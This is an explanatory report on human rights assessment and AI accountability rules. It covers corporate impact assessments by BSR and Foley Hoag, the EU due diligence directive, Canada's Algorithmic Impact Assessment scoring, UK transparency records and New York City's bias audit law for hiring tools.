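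The contact point offers the two sides mediation or a similar procedure, which both must agree to. When it closes the case, it must publish a final statement, which can include recommendations. If the dismissed union organisers complained about the software's seller, they might win a settlement through mediation, but if the seller refused to cooperate, the most they could get would be a public statement criticising it.

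No complaint centred on an AI product appears to have led to a published outcome by early December 2026. The closest well-known precedent concerns ordinary surveillance software. In 2013 Privacy International and other groups complained to the British contact point about Gamma International, whose software they believed Bahrain had used against activists. The contact point couldn't establish that Gamma had supplied Bahrain, but it criticised the company's lack of a human rights policy and due diligence. It had no power to order compensation or stop a sale.

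### BSR's assessment of Google's celebrity recognition service

In 2019 Google was developing a service that would let film and television companies search their footage for famous people. Before launch, it paid BSR (Business for Social Responsibility), a non-profit consultancy, to assess the service's possible effects on human rights. Google released a summary, BSR's *Google Celebrity Recognition API Human Rights Assessment* (2019), when it announced the service that October.

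In *Google's Human Rights by Design* (2019), Allison-Hope, Darnton and Lee of BSR list the rights they considered: privacy, freedom of expression, security, children's rights, non-discrimination and access to culture. BSR pointed out that celebrities can be vulnerable, because they attract harassment and hate speech on a far larger scale than most people. Face recognition software would also make it much easier for a government to order a broadcaster to find and cut every scene with a politically active actor. BSR thought the risk was lower for mainstream films than for news or closed-circuit television.

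| BSR's recommendation | Google's response |
|---|---|
| Limit the footage that customers can analyse | Allow only professionally filmed material that the customer owns or has adequate consent to use |
| Include only people who have deliberately sought a public role | Include only people whose main profession involves voluntarily being the subject of media attention |
| Let celebrities opt out | Remove people from the database at their request |
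| Decide which customers may buy the service | Sell only to media, entertainment and sports companies that declare a permitted use |
| Discuss real uses and possible misuse with customers, and train them | None given in the summary |

BSR's summary describes what Google intended to do, but Allison-Hope and colleagues confirm that Google adopted the first four measures before launch. VentureBeat reported at the time that Google's terms of service included the new definition of a celebrity. This is fairly good evidence that an early assessment can change a product, though Google might have introduced some of the limits anyway. It had published its AI principles in 2018, and Google's *Respecting rights* presents the assessment as a way of following them.

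The safeguards had gaps. An actor can opt out only if they know they are in the database. BSR had identified the inclusion of children as a risk, but the summary mentions no minimum age, and a child actor could fit Google's definition. BSR also acknowledged that Google would have little insight into how customers used the service, so it would be hard to tell whether they were following the terms.

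BSR's method included speaking to independent experts and people the service might affect, but the summary doesn't name them or give the number of interviews. BSR did not review data on the service's performance, which Google handled in a separate process. The summary therefore doesn't show whether the software recognised Black actors less reliably than white ones, although BSR listed unequal accuracy as a possible problem. Google funded the work, but BSR kept editorial control.

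Google Cloud announced the end of the service in September 2024 and shut it down a year later.

### Foley Hoag's assessment of Microsoft's sales to US police

Foley Hoag's *A Human Rights Impact Assessment of Microsoft's Enterprise Cloud and AI Technologies* (2023) is more recent and much more detailed. Microsoft's shareholders had filed a resolution asking the company to investigate whether its products contributed to abuses against Black, Indigenous and other people of colour, and they withdrew it when Microsoft agreed to commission a study. Foley Hoag, a law firm, examined cloud and AI products licensed to American police and immigration authorities.

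The lawyers considered rights including equality, privacy, asylum, freedom of expression and freedom from arbitrary detention. They consulted more than 50 people, including 11 senior Microsoft executives and representatives of 35 outside organisations, most of which agreed to be named. Those from outside Microsoft included members of racial justice and immigrant rights groups, academics and former officials. Foley Hoag doesn't list people who had been stopped by the police or detained, so it seems to have heard about their experiences mainly through others.

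The assessors found no case in which Microsoft itself caused harm. It usually supplied a platform on which other firms built software, and the assessors thought this distance weakened its responsibility, though they found the UN Guiding Principles unclear about how much. They were stricter when Microsoft's consultants had helped develop a product, as with the New York police department's Domain Awareness System, and thought the company then had at least a responsibility to reduce the harm.

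Foley Hoag recommended that Microsoft work to reduce harmful uses of its products even when it provides only the platform, and consider helping to remedy harm where its consultants were involved. It also advised the company to seek civil society's views on product design, put stronger human rights terms in contracts and give its human rights team more influence.

The main weakness was the scope. The shareholders' resolution had covered military customers, but Microsoft excluded them, arguing that they would make the study too broad. The assessors discussed this exclusion with roughly 20 civil society representatives, many of whom were disappointed. The assessors also didn't read individual contracts, which contain confidential information. Open MIC, a shareholder advocacy group that Foley Hoag had interviewed, criticized the assessment in *Microsoft’s 2023 HRIA Misses the Mark on Expectations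 for the Tech Sector*.

In 2025 The Guardian published allegations that a unit of Israel's defence ministry had used Microsoft's technology for mass surveillance of civilians. Microsoft had already hired another law firm to investigate its work with the ministry, and in September it disabled some of the unit's services, according to its *Human Rights Transparency Report 2025* (2025). A study of American military contracts might not have uncovered the alleged surveillance, but some of Foley Hoag's interviewees had warned that foreign governments could use Microsoft's military products to commit atrocities.

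IPJC, a faith-based justice organisation, cited the Israeli case in a shareholder proposal arguing that Microsoft's due diligence was ineffective (IPJC, 2026). Microsoft acted on evidence of misuse, as due diligence requires. But due diligence is also supposed to prevent harm, and Microsoft found the evidence after journalists had published detailed allegations.

### How many companies publish assessments

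The best count comes from *Tech sector progress on AI accountability threatens to stall*, a publication by the World Benchmarking Alliance, a non-profit that ranks large companies. The Alliance looked for public evidence from 200 technology companies, from chip makers to online platforms.

| What the company had disclosed | Companies out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Principles for AI | 77 |
| Respect for human rights within those principles | 41 |
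| A commitment to a regional or international AI framework | 38 |
| How it governs AI internally | 24 |
| Comprehensive human rights impact assessments of the AI it develops, buys or uses | 0 |

The Alliance's test was demanding, so the zero doesn't mean that no company assesses anything. The Alliance wanted to know an assessment's scope, which groups of people and functions of the AI it covered, and what it found. Foley Hoag's study of Microsoft came closest to meeting this test. Other companies may do good assessments in private. BSR's *Human Rights Assessments in the Decisive Decade* notes that most of the assessments BSR has carried out for technology companies are unpublished, so an outsider can't tell these companies from ones that have done nothing.

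Progress on the easier measures has also slowed. Nine companies published AI principles for the first time in 2025, down from 19 in 2024. More encouragingly, the Alliance's summary of the latest index from Ranking Digital Rights, which scores technology companies on privacy and freedom of expression, reports that large companies had adopted detailed new policies on their algorithms and become more open about them. However, these policies describe what companies intend to do and don't show how their products affect people, as an assessment should.

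None of the leading AI developers appears to publish a human rights assessment for each model it releases. Microsoft has come closest. In 2024 it commissioned an assessment of how it develops and deploys generative AI, and it has published an executive summary. The assessment covers a whole class of technology, so it can't show how the risks differ between models. BSR's *Human Rights Across the Generative AI Value Chain* assesses the industry rather than one company's product.

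Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish system cards, which report safety tests on a new model. These can contain relevant evidence, for example about bias or dangerous advice, but they mostly describe how the model behaves in tests. In a human rights assessment, the developer would also consider who is likely to use the model and against whom, consult those people, and explain how they could get a remedy.

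### The EU's due diligence law

The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, adopted in 2024, was going to require large companies in every industry to carry out due diligence. The OECD matches the directive's articles to all six steps in its own guidance, from writing a policy to providing a remedy. Business groups and several governments campaigned against the cost of the directive, and in February 2026 the EU adopted amendments that narrowed and delayed it.

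| | As adopted in 2024 | After the 2026 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| EU companies covered | More than 1,000 employees and worldwide turnover above €450 million | More than 5,000 employees and worldwide turnover above €1.5 billion |
| Companies from outside the EU | EU turnover above €450 million | EU turnover above €1.5 billion |
| Largest fine | Each country's maximum had to be at least 5 per cent of worldwide turnover | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover |
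| Compensation for victims | An EU-wide rule on companies' liability | National law decides when a company is liable |
| Start | In stages from July 2027 | July 2029 |

The biggest American technology companies sell enough in Europe to remain covered. A hiring-software supplier with 300 employees was too small to be covered even by the original version.

Even before the amendments, the Directive largely left out harms from how customers use a company's products, and for AI this limit matters as much as the cuts. The Directive covers a company's own operations, its subsidiaries and its suppliers, but it covers customers and other partners further down the chain only if they distribute, transport or store its products on its behalf. A model developer would have to examine whether the contractors who label its data are underpaid or traumatised, but generally not whether an employer uses the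 model to find union organisers or a police force uses it to track protesters. BSR and Foley Hoag spent most of their time on these harms from customers' use.

### Should due diligence be compulsory?

In *AI governance at a crossroads* (2026), the World Benchmarking Alliance reports that it could not find one comprehensive published human rights assessment of AI among 200 companies, 15 years after the UN Guiding Principles were adopted. It therefore calls for companies to be required to carry out robust and transparent assessments. When assessments are voluntary, companies can also leave out the most awkward part of their business, as Microsoft did with its military contracts, whereas a law could set a minimum scope.

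BSR warned that if Google refused to sell celebrity recognition to a risky customer, a less careful rival might step in, and the same abuse would happen anyway. A duty on every supplier would remove much of the competitive disadvantage of refusing, and BSR concluded that regulation might be needed.

Companies and their trade associations object that due diligence laws are expensive and overlap with other rules, such as the AI Act and data protection law. They also say large companies will pass the work on to small suppliers through long questionnaires. The OECD takes this concern seriously and advises companies to match their effort to their size and the severity of the harm. The overlap is smaller than it appears, however, because the AI Act covers little about data labellers or remedies for people harmed by AI systems.

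The objection that suppliers can't see what their customers do is harder to answer. A cloud company that read its customers' files to look for abuses would violate privacy on a huge scale. But it usually knows who the customer is, what the customer has said it wants and whether its own consultants are helping to build the system. A law could require suppliers to check those facts for high-risk sales without making them monitor everyone.

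Companies also fear that cutting off customers will achieve little. Microsoft told Foley Hoag's assessors that, in a democracy with a working legal system, it can influence a government agency more by keeping it as a customer. This may be true in some cases, and the OECD also prefers continued engagement where improvement is a realistic prospect. Outsiders can judge the claim only if the company reports what it asked the agency to change and whether the agency made those changes.

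Liability could make assessments less honest. A company that knows victims' lawyers will read its assessment may leave out the worst risks, or hire consultants to describe them vaguely. Lawmakers could reduce this incentive by penalising companies that fail to look for serious risks, and by counting prompt action on a recorded risk in a company's favour.

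## Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment

Canadian government departments have had to assess many of their automated systems since April 2020, while most technology companies can still choose whether to assess their own effects on human rights. The EU's Article 27 assessments become compulsory more than seven years after Canada's. The Canadian rule, the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, was one of the first of its kind. A minister launched it on 4 March 2019, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Ensuring responsible use of artificial intelligence to improve government services for Canadians* (2019).

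The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers that oversees federal spending and administration, issued the directive as an internal government rule rather than a statute, so it binds departments but not the companies that supply them.

The directive still affects suppliers through their contracts. A department that buys a system has the same duties as one that builds its own. Under the 2023 text, reproduced in Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, departments must also keep the right to test a supplier's software, or have outsiders test it, if an audit, investigation or court case requires it. A company that sells CV-screening software can tell an ISO/IEC 42001 certifier that its code is too sensitive to share, but a federal department has to insist on access.

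### Who must comply

The directive covers about 97 federal institutions, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. It applies when a system makes or helps make an administrative decision, meaning one that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. Examples include decisions on visas, benefits and public service jobs. The directive covers even systems that only give an officer a score or a summary of someone's file, whether or not they use AI. It also protects federal employees and people abroad who aren't Canadian.

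| Covered | Not covered |
|---|---|
| Software that filters CVs to choose candidates for interview | Software that checks whether a form has any empty fields |
| A chatbot that recommends a course of action to an officer | A chatbot that directs the public to government websites |
| Sorting applications by criteria that a machine worked out | Sorting applications by age or province, as a law prescribes |
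| A pilot that affects real applicants | A test on sample data |

The biggest gap in the directive's coverage is probably the Canada Revenue Agency, which collects taxes and is exempt because of the statute that created it. The armed forces are also exempt, although the Department of National Defence is not. National security systems are exempt, but the guide urges departments to follow every requirement they can without harming security. A department that can't comply with a particular requirement can explain why and ask a government review board for an exception.

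Systems that departments developed or bought before April 2020 are exempt unless a department has significantly modified them. This might exempt Chinook, a tool that immigration officers have used since 2018 to read condensed versions of visa files. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reports that lawyers worried about officers relying on these summaries and on standard refusal wording. The immigration department replies that Chinook is based on Microsoft Excel, isn't AI and makes no decisions. Those points wouldn't exempt a new tool, because the directive covers even simple software that only informs an officer.

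### How the score works

Departments assess a system by filling in an online questionnaire. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, last updated in May 2026, describes a version with 65 questions about risk. Answers that indicate more risk add more points.

| Area | Questions | Maximum points | What the questions cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | Reasons for automating, and whether the service is for disadvantaged groups |
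| System | 9 | 17 | What the system can do and who developed it |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | Whether it can explain its results and whether it keeps learning |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | The kind of decision |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | Effects on rights, health and income, and how long they last |
| Data | 16 | 55 | Personal information, security, bias and accuracy |
| Total | 65 | 169 | |

The impact questions refer directly to rights and freedoms, equality, dignity and privacy, whereas the main clauses of ISO/IEC 42001 don't mention human rights. But the data questions are worth slightly more points than the impact questions, so a fairly harmless system that uses a lot of sensitive data could score higher than a more harmful one that uses little.

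Another 41 questions ask what the department has done to reduce the risks. They are worth up to 77 points, of which 10 are for consultation and 67 for measures on data quality, fair procedure and privacy. The department then works out its result in four steps:

1. It adds up the risk points to get the raw impact score.
2. It adds up the points for its safeguards to get the mitigation score.
3. If the mitigation score is at least 80 per cent of the maximum, which means 62 points or more, it deducts 15 per cent from the raw impact score.
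4. It divides the result by 169 to get a percentage, which determines the impact level.

Each level brings its own duties. The table summarises the main ones in the 2023 text, which the Treasury Board has since amended.

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
| Expected impact | Little or none | Moderate | High | Very high |
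| Notice | None | A plain-language notice that software is involved | The notice, plus a published description of the system | As Level III |
| Explanation | A general one, published for common results | One for each person refused | As Level II | As Level II |
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Human involvement | Not required | Not required | A person must make the final decision | As Level III |
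| Approval to operate | None | None | The department's most senior official | The Treasury Board |

Suppose a department buys software that screens CVs for public service jobs. The software's raw impact score is 93 out of 169, or 55 per cent, which would put it at Level III. But the department has earned 64 of the 77 mitigation points, or 83 per cent, so the raw score is reduced by 15 per cent, or about 14 points. The remaining 79 points are 47 per cent of the maximum, which puts the software at Level II.

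The department can now let the software reject applicants without a person making the final decision. It no longer has to publish a description of how the system works or get its most senior official's approval. It still has to tell applicants about the software, explain each rejection and have at least one expert review the system.

A drop from Level II to Level I removes even more requirements. If the raw score had been 28 per cent, the same deduction would have reduced it to 24 per cent. The department would then not have to notify applicants, give them individual explanations or get a peer review.

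### Is the reduction a good idea?

The reduction gives departments a reason to add safeguards early, when a system is easy to change. It also saves effort on systems whose risks are under control. However, some of the safeguards that count toward the reduction are poor substitutes for the ones a department can then drop. Secure data storage, for example, doesn't replace a person who might notice that the software has misread a qualified applicant's CV.

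A department can also earn the reduction without consulting anyone, because the other safeguards are worth 67 points, or 87 per cent of the maximum, which is well above the threshold. A department gets the full reduction at 62 points and none below that, so staff who are one point short have a strong incentive to interpret their answers more generously.

Another problem is that staff who don't know the answer to a question are instructed to choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for questions about safeguards, because the department gets no credit for a measure it can't confirm. But for questions about risk, a department that has never investigated whether its software disadvantages disabled applicants could get a lower risk score than one that has investigated and found a problem.

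All of this matters more because the department calculates its own score. The World Privacy Forum (2024), a privacy research group, points out that similar tools from Dubai and Ghana also rely on self-assessment. An outside expert may notice a doubtful answer, but the department doesn't need an outside expert if its answers put the system at Level I.

Departments should complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before launch, to check that the answers match the system they built. They publish the second version in English and French on the government's open data portal. After launch, they must update it on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

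### Two published assessments

One published document, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, covers software for employment insurance, the Canadian unemployment benefit. The software uses machine learning to help staff manage their workload. Staff deal with active claims first. If a claimant asks about their file, an officer goes ahead with a recalculation. A separate branch reviews undeclared issues that may be contentious.

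The department gave the software 30 risk points and 29 mitigation points. The mitigation points weren't enough for the reduction, but the software was at Level I without it. The department therefore didn't have to notify claimants, arrange a peer review or complete a Gender-based Analysis Plus, a study of how a policy affects people according to their sex, disability and other characteristics.

Without a notice, claimants have less reason to ask about their file, so the people most likely to get a recalculation are those who already suspect a mistake. The software's low impact level may still be justified, because a delay in reviewing a file is usually less serious than losing a benefit.

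The software may also have come close to Level II. An earlier version of the questionnaire, which the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat was using in 2024, had a maximum of 126 risk points. If the department used that version, its 30 points came to 24 per cent, and about three more would have taken the software to Level II. On the current version, 30 points would be 18 per cent. Readers therefore need to know which version each department used to compare point totals.

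The second example has higher stakes. The immigration department uses software to sort visitor visa applications from abroad by risk, which affects how quickly officers deal with them. The department says the software never refuses anyone, and has published both the impact assessment and a peer review by the National Research Council, a federal research organisation.

Das and colleagues compared these documents with discussions among applicants on Reddit. The official documents emphasised transparency, fair procedure and limited impacts. But applicants didn't understand how the department reached its decisions, and tried to work out the criteria by comparing their results with other people's. They also described long, uncertain waits. The study found that the assessment didn't adequately cover this harm, even though the software helps to determine who waits longest.

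Reddit users aren't typical of all applicants, and people with bad experiences are probably more likely to post. Their complaints were about the whole visa process, so the study can't show how much of the delay the software caused. The study is better evidence that publishing an assessment doesn't ensure that applicants understand it.

### How many systems have an assessment

In April 2024 Joanna Redden, a researcher at Western University in Ontario, published a list of 303 automated tools in Canadian government, most of them federal. The federal government had published only about 20 impact assessments by then. It has published more since, mostly at the two lowest impact levels, but still far fewer than the number of AI systems it uses.

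The government's own list is longer than Redden's. On 28 November 2025, the government launched a public register of over 400 AI systems at 42 institutions, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025). The register leaves out AI features in low-risk commercial products, such as spell checkers.

Most of the difference may have causes other than departments breaking the rules. The register includes research projects, pilots, systems that are no longer in use and tools that play no part in decisions about people. Some decision-making systems will also be older than April 2020. Conversely, a department may have published an assessment of a rules-based system that isn't AI and so isn't in the register. Counting the missing assessments would require deciding which systems in the register the directive covers, and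 the entries don't give enough detail for that.

*Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) examined all 409 entries in the register and found that 86 per cent of the systems were for internal use, mainly to improve efficiency. A tool that only officials see can still affect the public, for example by influencing who gets a visa. The entries describe what each system does, who developed it and what data it uses, but they say little about how much discretion staff have, what training they get or how uncertain the results are. The paper concludes that the register makes AI visible but doesn't make it easier to challenge.

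The government compiled the first version of the register from existing records, including impact assessments and answers to questions in Parliament. It acknowledged that some entries were incomplete, and Government of Canada (2025) calls the register a "minimum viable product". A public consultation on improvements ran from January to March 2026, according to the Government of Canada's *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment*. The second version, due by the end of 2026, is supposed to cover how developers trained each model and what they did about bias, which would make the register much more useful for finding missing assessments.

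### What the reviews changed

Treasury Board officials are supposed to review the directive every two years but have done so more often. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) summarises the first four reviews.

| Review | Main result or aim |
|---|---|
| First, 2020–21 | Stronger rules on transparency and quality |
| Second, 2021–22 | Guidelines on what the requirements mean |
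| Third, 2022–23 | Wider scope, and new questions about disability and the reasons for automating |
| Fourth, 2024–25 | Better monitoring of compliance, and more attention to human rights |

In the third review, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat found that the rules didn't specify when departments had to publish an assessment or require them to publish anything about the peer review. A department could therefore launch a system, publish the assessment much later and withhold the peer reviewer's criticisms. The Secretariat also found that departments didn't have to justify using AI. Participants in the consultation asked for stronger oversight, a public register, and assessments that were better and easier to find.

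The amendments of April 2023 fixed several of these problems. They extended the directive to internal services, such as recruitment, and required departments to publish the assessment and the findings of any peer review before launch, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes. Departments had until April 2024 to make existing systems comply with new duties, including those on explanations, bias testing and peer review, according to AGORA's copy of the *Directive on Automated Decision-Making (Canada)*.

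By the fourth review, officials were more concerned about whether departments were complying at all. They proposed that a senior official in each department confirm compliance in a signed report before a system is launched, and that the secretariat publish a summary of these reports every year. They also wanted departments to test whether a system might infringe human rights, whereas the 2023 text referred only to bias and other unfair effects. Finally, they proposed requiring departments to record complaints and every case in which staff overruled the software, and to use these records to correct problems.

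The amended directive seems to include at least some of these ideas. The current guidance on the questionnaire mentions formal approval of assessments and a second reporting requirement, neither of which was in the 2023 text. Departments had until 24 June 2026 to bring existing systems into compliance, according to *SCITUS* (2026). That deadline is too recent to tell whether more departments are publishing assessments on time.

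### Who checks, and what happens to a department that fails

The secretariat's Office of the Chief Information Officer oversees compliance. It also writes the questionnaire and helps departments fill it in and publish it. The office therefore knows the assessments well, but it is part of the government it is checking and has reason to keep good relations with the departments it advises. At Level II and above, the department also chooses its own peer reviewer. Publishing the review lets other experts read it, which reduces the temptation to choose a lenient reviewer.

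Under the 2023 text, the Treasury Board can impose any measure it considers appropriate within the limits of the Financial Administration Act. A separate framework sets out possible consequences for institutions and individual officials. The fourth review proposed deleting this part of the directive, but only because a broader policy already covered it.

As of December 2026, the government doesn't appear to have announced any sanction under the directive. It may have dealt with some failures privately, but departments can't learn much from private penalties about the consequences of ignoring the rules. The directive doesn't provide compensation to people affected by a decision. It only requires the department to tell them about any existing way to challenge the decision, such as an appeal.

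### The United Kingdom's transparency records

The British government requires departments to publish records of algorithmic tools, but not to score their risks. Its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that interact with the public directly. A record begins with a short, plain description of what the tool does and why the organisation uses it. It then explains in more detail who is responsible, how the tool fits into the decision, how people oversee it, what data it uses, what risks the organisation has identified and what impact assessments it has carried out. The standard became mandatory for central government departments in February 2024, through government policy rather than law, and later for some other public bodies. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported that departments had published only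 33 records by January 2025, although they have published more since.

A British record is probably easier for an ordinary reader to understand than a Canadian assessment, because it describes the tool in prose instead of listing scored answers. But it doesn't assign the tool an impact level, so it triggers no further duties. If a British department reported that its benefits software rejected claims without any human check, it would have met the recording standard, though other laws might still forbid the practice. A Canadian department with the same software would have to put a person in charge of the final decision if its score reached Level III.

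## New York City's bias audit law for hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 applies to private employers, unlike Canada's directive, which binds only government departments, and the EU's Article 27, which leaves out most private employers. It bans them from using certain hiring software unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The city council passed the law in November 2021, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes New York as the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

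### What an employer has to do

The duties fall on employers and employment agencies, not on the vendors that develop the software. They cover jobs at an office in the city, even part-time, and remote jobs attached to a city office. Before using a covered tool, the employer must:

1. get a bias audit from an independent auditor, and a new one every year
2. publish a summary of the results on the jobs section of its website, including the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group and how each group fared
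3. tell applicants who live in the city, at least ten business days in advance, that it will use the tool and what the tool will assess

The notice may not help applicants much. The employer can post one general notice on its website instead of writing to each applicant. The notice must explain how to request another selection process, but the employer doesn't have to provide one unless another law, such as disability law, requires it.

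The audit covers only sex, race and ethnicity, so software that marked down disabled or older applicants could still get perfect results.

New York City Council's *Local Law 144* (2021) sets fines of up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of use counts as a separate violation. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year. The law gives applicants no new right to sue, though they can still bring discrimination claims under other laws.

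### How employers can decide that the law doesn't apply

The law covers tools that produce a score, classification or recommendation and "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in screening people for a job or promotion. In NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), that phrase has a narrow meaning. A tool counts only if the employer does at least one of the following:

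- relies on the tool's output alone
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion
- uses the output to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including a person's decision

Suppose two employers buy the same CV-scoring software and combine its score with two other criteria.

| | Weight of the software's score | Weight of experience | Weight of interview | Does the law apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
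| Employer A | 50% | 25% | 25% | Yes |
| Employer B | One third | One third | One third | No |

Employer B doesn't have to get the software audited or notify its applicants, even though the software reads their CVs in the same way. If B relied on the score alone at the stage of choosing whom to interview, the law should apply. But outsiders can't see how B uses the score, and B doesn't have to tell anyone it has concluded that the law doesn't apply, or justify that conclusion.

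Industry lobbying helped shape this definition, according to *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024). Wright and colleagues recommend basing the law's scope on a tool's purpose. Any software that reduces an applicant to a score or rank would then need an audit, however much weight the employer said it gave the result.

### The impact ratio

The main figure in every audit is the impact ratio:

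impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose a tool screens 100 men and 100 women.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 100 | 50 | 50% | 1.0 |
| Women | 100 | 30 | 30% | 0.6 |

A ratio of 0.6 means women advance at 60 per cent of the men's rate. The auditor does the same calculation for each racial and ethnic group, and for combinations such as Hispanic women.

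Combining sex and race can reveal gaps that don't show up in the broader categories. In one of DCWP's worked examples, the ratio is 0.979 for women and 0.85 for Native Americans, but 0.789 for Native American women. However, that last group has only 17 people, and selecting one more of them would raise the ratio to 0.90. To avoid such erratic results, auditors may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. The summary must still give the group's size and selection rate, so a reader can work out the ratio.

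Many tools score applicants without selecting anyone. For these tools, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can miss a gap in who gets interviewed. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the ratio is 1.0, which indicates no disparity. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 16 of them are men, a woman's chance of an interview is a quarter of a man's.

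An auditor may combine results from several employers and different kinds of job, which can also hide a gap between groups. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women for warehouse jobs, and 20 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women for office jobs. The lower ratio is 0.4 for each kind of job, but the pooled ratio is 1.0 because the tool selects 70 of 200 people of each sex. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) criticises the city's guidance for ignoring the difference between combined ratios and ratios for each position.

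### No pass mark

An employer with a ratio of 0.6 has to publish it but can keep using the tool. The city's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), 2023), confirms that the law requires no specific action whatever the audit shows. Another of DCWP's worked examples is a "culture fit" test in which Asian women have a ratio of 0.33.

Employers still pay attention to 0.8 because of the four-fifths rule in federal employment practice. Under this rule, federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, which is disadvantage to a group whether or not the employer intended it. In the example with 100 men and 100 women, the tool would have to select at least 40 women to reach four-fifths of the men's rate.

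The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that handles job discrimination, calls the four-fifths rule "merely a rule of thumb". An employer whose tool has an impact ratio below 0.8 may be able to defend it by showing that it measures something the job requires, and an employer can still lose a case over a tool with a ratio above 0.8.

The law requires employers to publish figures that could help someone sue them. An employer with an impact ratio of 0.6 may decide that a city fine for not publishing is cheaper than a discrimination case. Wright and colleagues note that no federal body has offered a safe harbour (protection from liability) to employers that disclose their results.

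Federal enforcement against unintentional adverse impact may be weakening. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) describes a June 2026 federal memo arguing that such enforcement contradicts Title VII, the main US law on job discrimination. If federal agencies follow the memo, a published ratio below 0.8 will matter mostly in private lawsuits and in cases brought by states and cities.

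### What auditors told researchers

*Auditing Work*, based on interviews by Groves and colleagues with 16 experts and practitioners, concludes that the law failed to create an effective auditing regime. Auditors said they had trouble getting the data they needed. The employer usually pays for the audit, but the vendor that rents out the tool has the model and its training data. Some auditors also worried that the rules are so open to interpretation that a dishonest company could choose whichever data made its tool look fair.

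New York City left auditors to decide how to access the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), which uses the law as a case study.

The rules on independence are more specific. An auditor can't have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, can't work for the employer or vendor during the audit, and can't have a significant financial interest in either. But the employer or vendor still chooses and pays the auditor, similar to how companies do for ISO/IEC 42001 certification. The city doesn't approve auditors and has no rules resembling accreditation. The people interviewed disagreed widely about who counts as a legitimate auditor.

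Several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. Some believed that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below the four-fifths threshold. Auditors sell audits, so they benefit if the problem seems common, but they are also among the few people who have seen the unpublished results.

### The search for audits at 391 employers

Wright and colleagues tested whether a determined applicant could find the documents. They trained 155 Cornell University students to search as if they were looking for a job. Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, the students searched the websites of 391 employers, along with their pages on LinkedIn and Indeed, for up to 30 minutes each. The researchers then checked the findings and asked employers to correct any mistakes.

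| | Employers | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had posted both. The sample came mainly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about shops or restaurants. The students also didn't apply for any jobs, so they couldn't see notices that employers send only to applicants.

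Wright and colleagues list seven possible reasons for a missing document, and an employer's legal position depends on the reason. The missing documents therefore do not show that 95 per cent of these employers were breaking the law.

| Possible reason | Would the employer be in breach? |
|---|---|
| It doesn't use such a tool | No |
| It uses one but has never heard of the law | Yes, if the tool is covered |
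| It decided that its tool isn't covered | Only if it was mistaken |
| It uses a covered tool while still looking for an auditor | Yes |
| It got an audit but kept the results private to reduce its legal risk | Yes, if it uses the tool |
| It sent the notice by email or post | No, as far as the notice is concerned |
| It posted the documents somewhere hard to find | Possibly, since the summary must be clear and conspicuous |

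Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance". The public can count the employers that comply but not those that don't. Of the 26 employers that completed a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One said it had stopped using such tools for New York jobs in order to comply, so the law seems to have changed some behaviour. But nobody can tell whether the people who replaced the software treat applicants more fairly.

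### What the published audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent more than a year collecting every audit they could find. By early November 2024 they had 116 audits from 44 reports posted by 31 organisations. They found audits for about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies.

Fifty-three per cent of the audits contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. Wright and colleagues had found only nine such ratios among 386. The two results are compatible, because one audit can contain more than a dozen ratios and counts towards the 53 per cent if any of them is below 0.8. The later sample was also much larger.

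Missing data make even the good results uncertain. In 83 per cent of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.9, but another 40 applicants didn't state their sex. If all 40 were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's rate would be 45 out of 140, or 32 per cent, and the ratio would fall to 0.64.

Gerchick and colleagues repeated this worst-case calculation for the audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing data, and found that 70 per cent of the ratios could be below 0.8. The worst case is unlikely. When they assumed instead that the applicants with missing data had the same mix of sex and race as the other applicants, the figure fell to 28 per cent.

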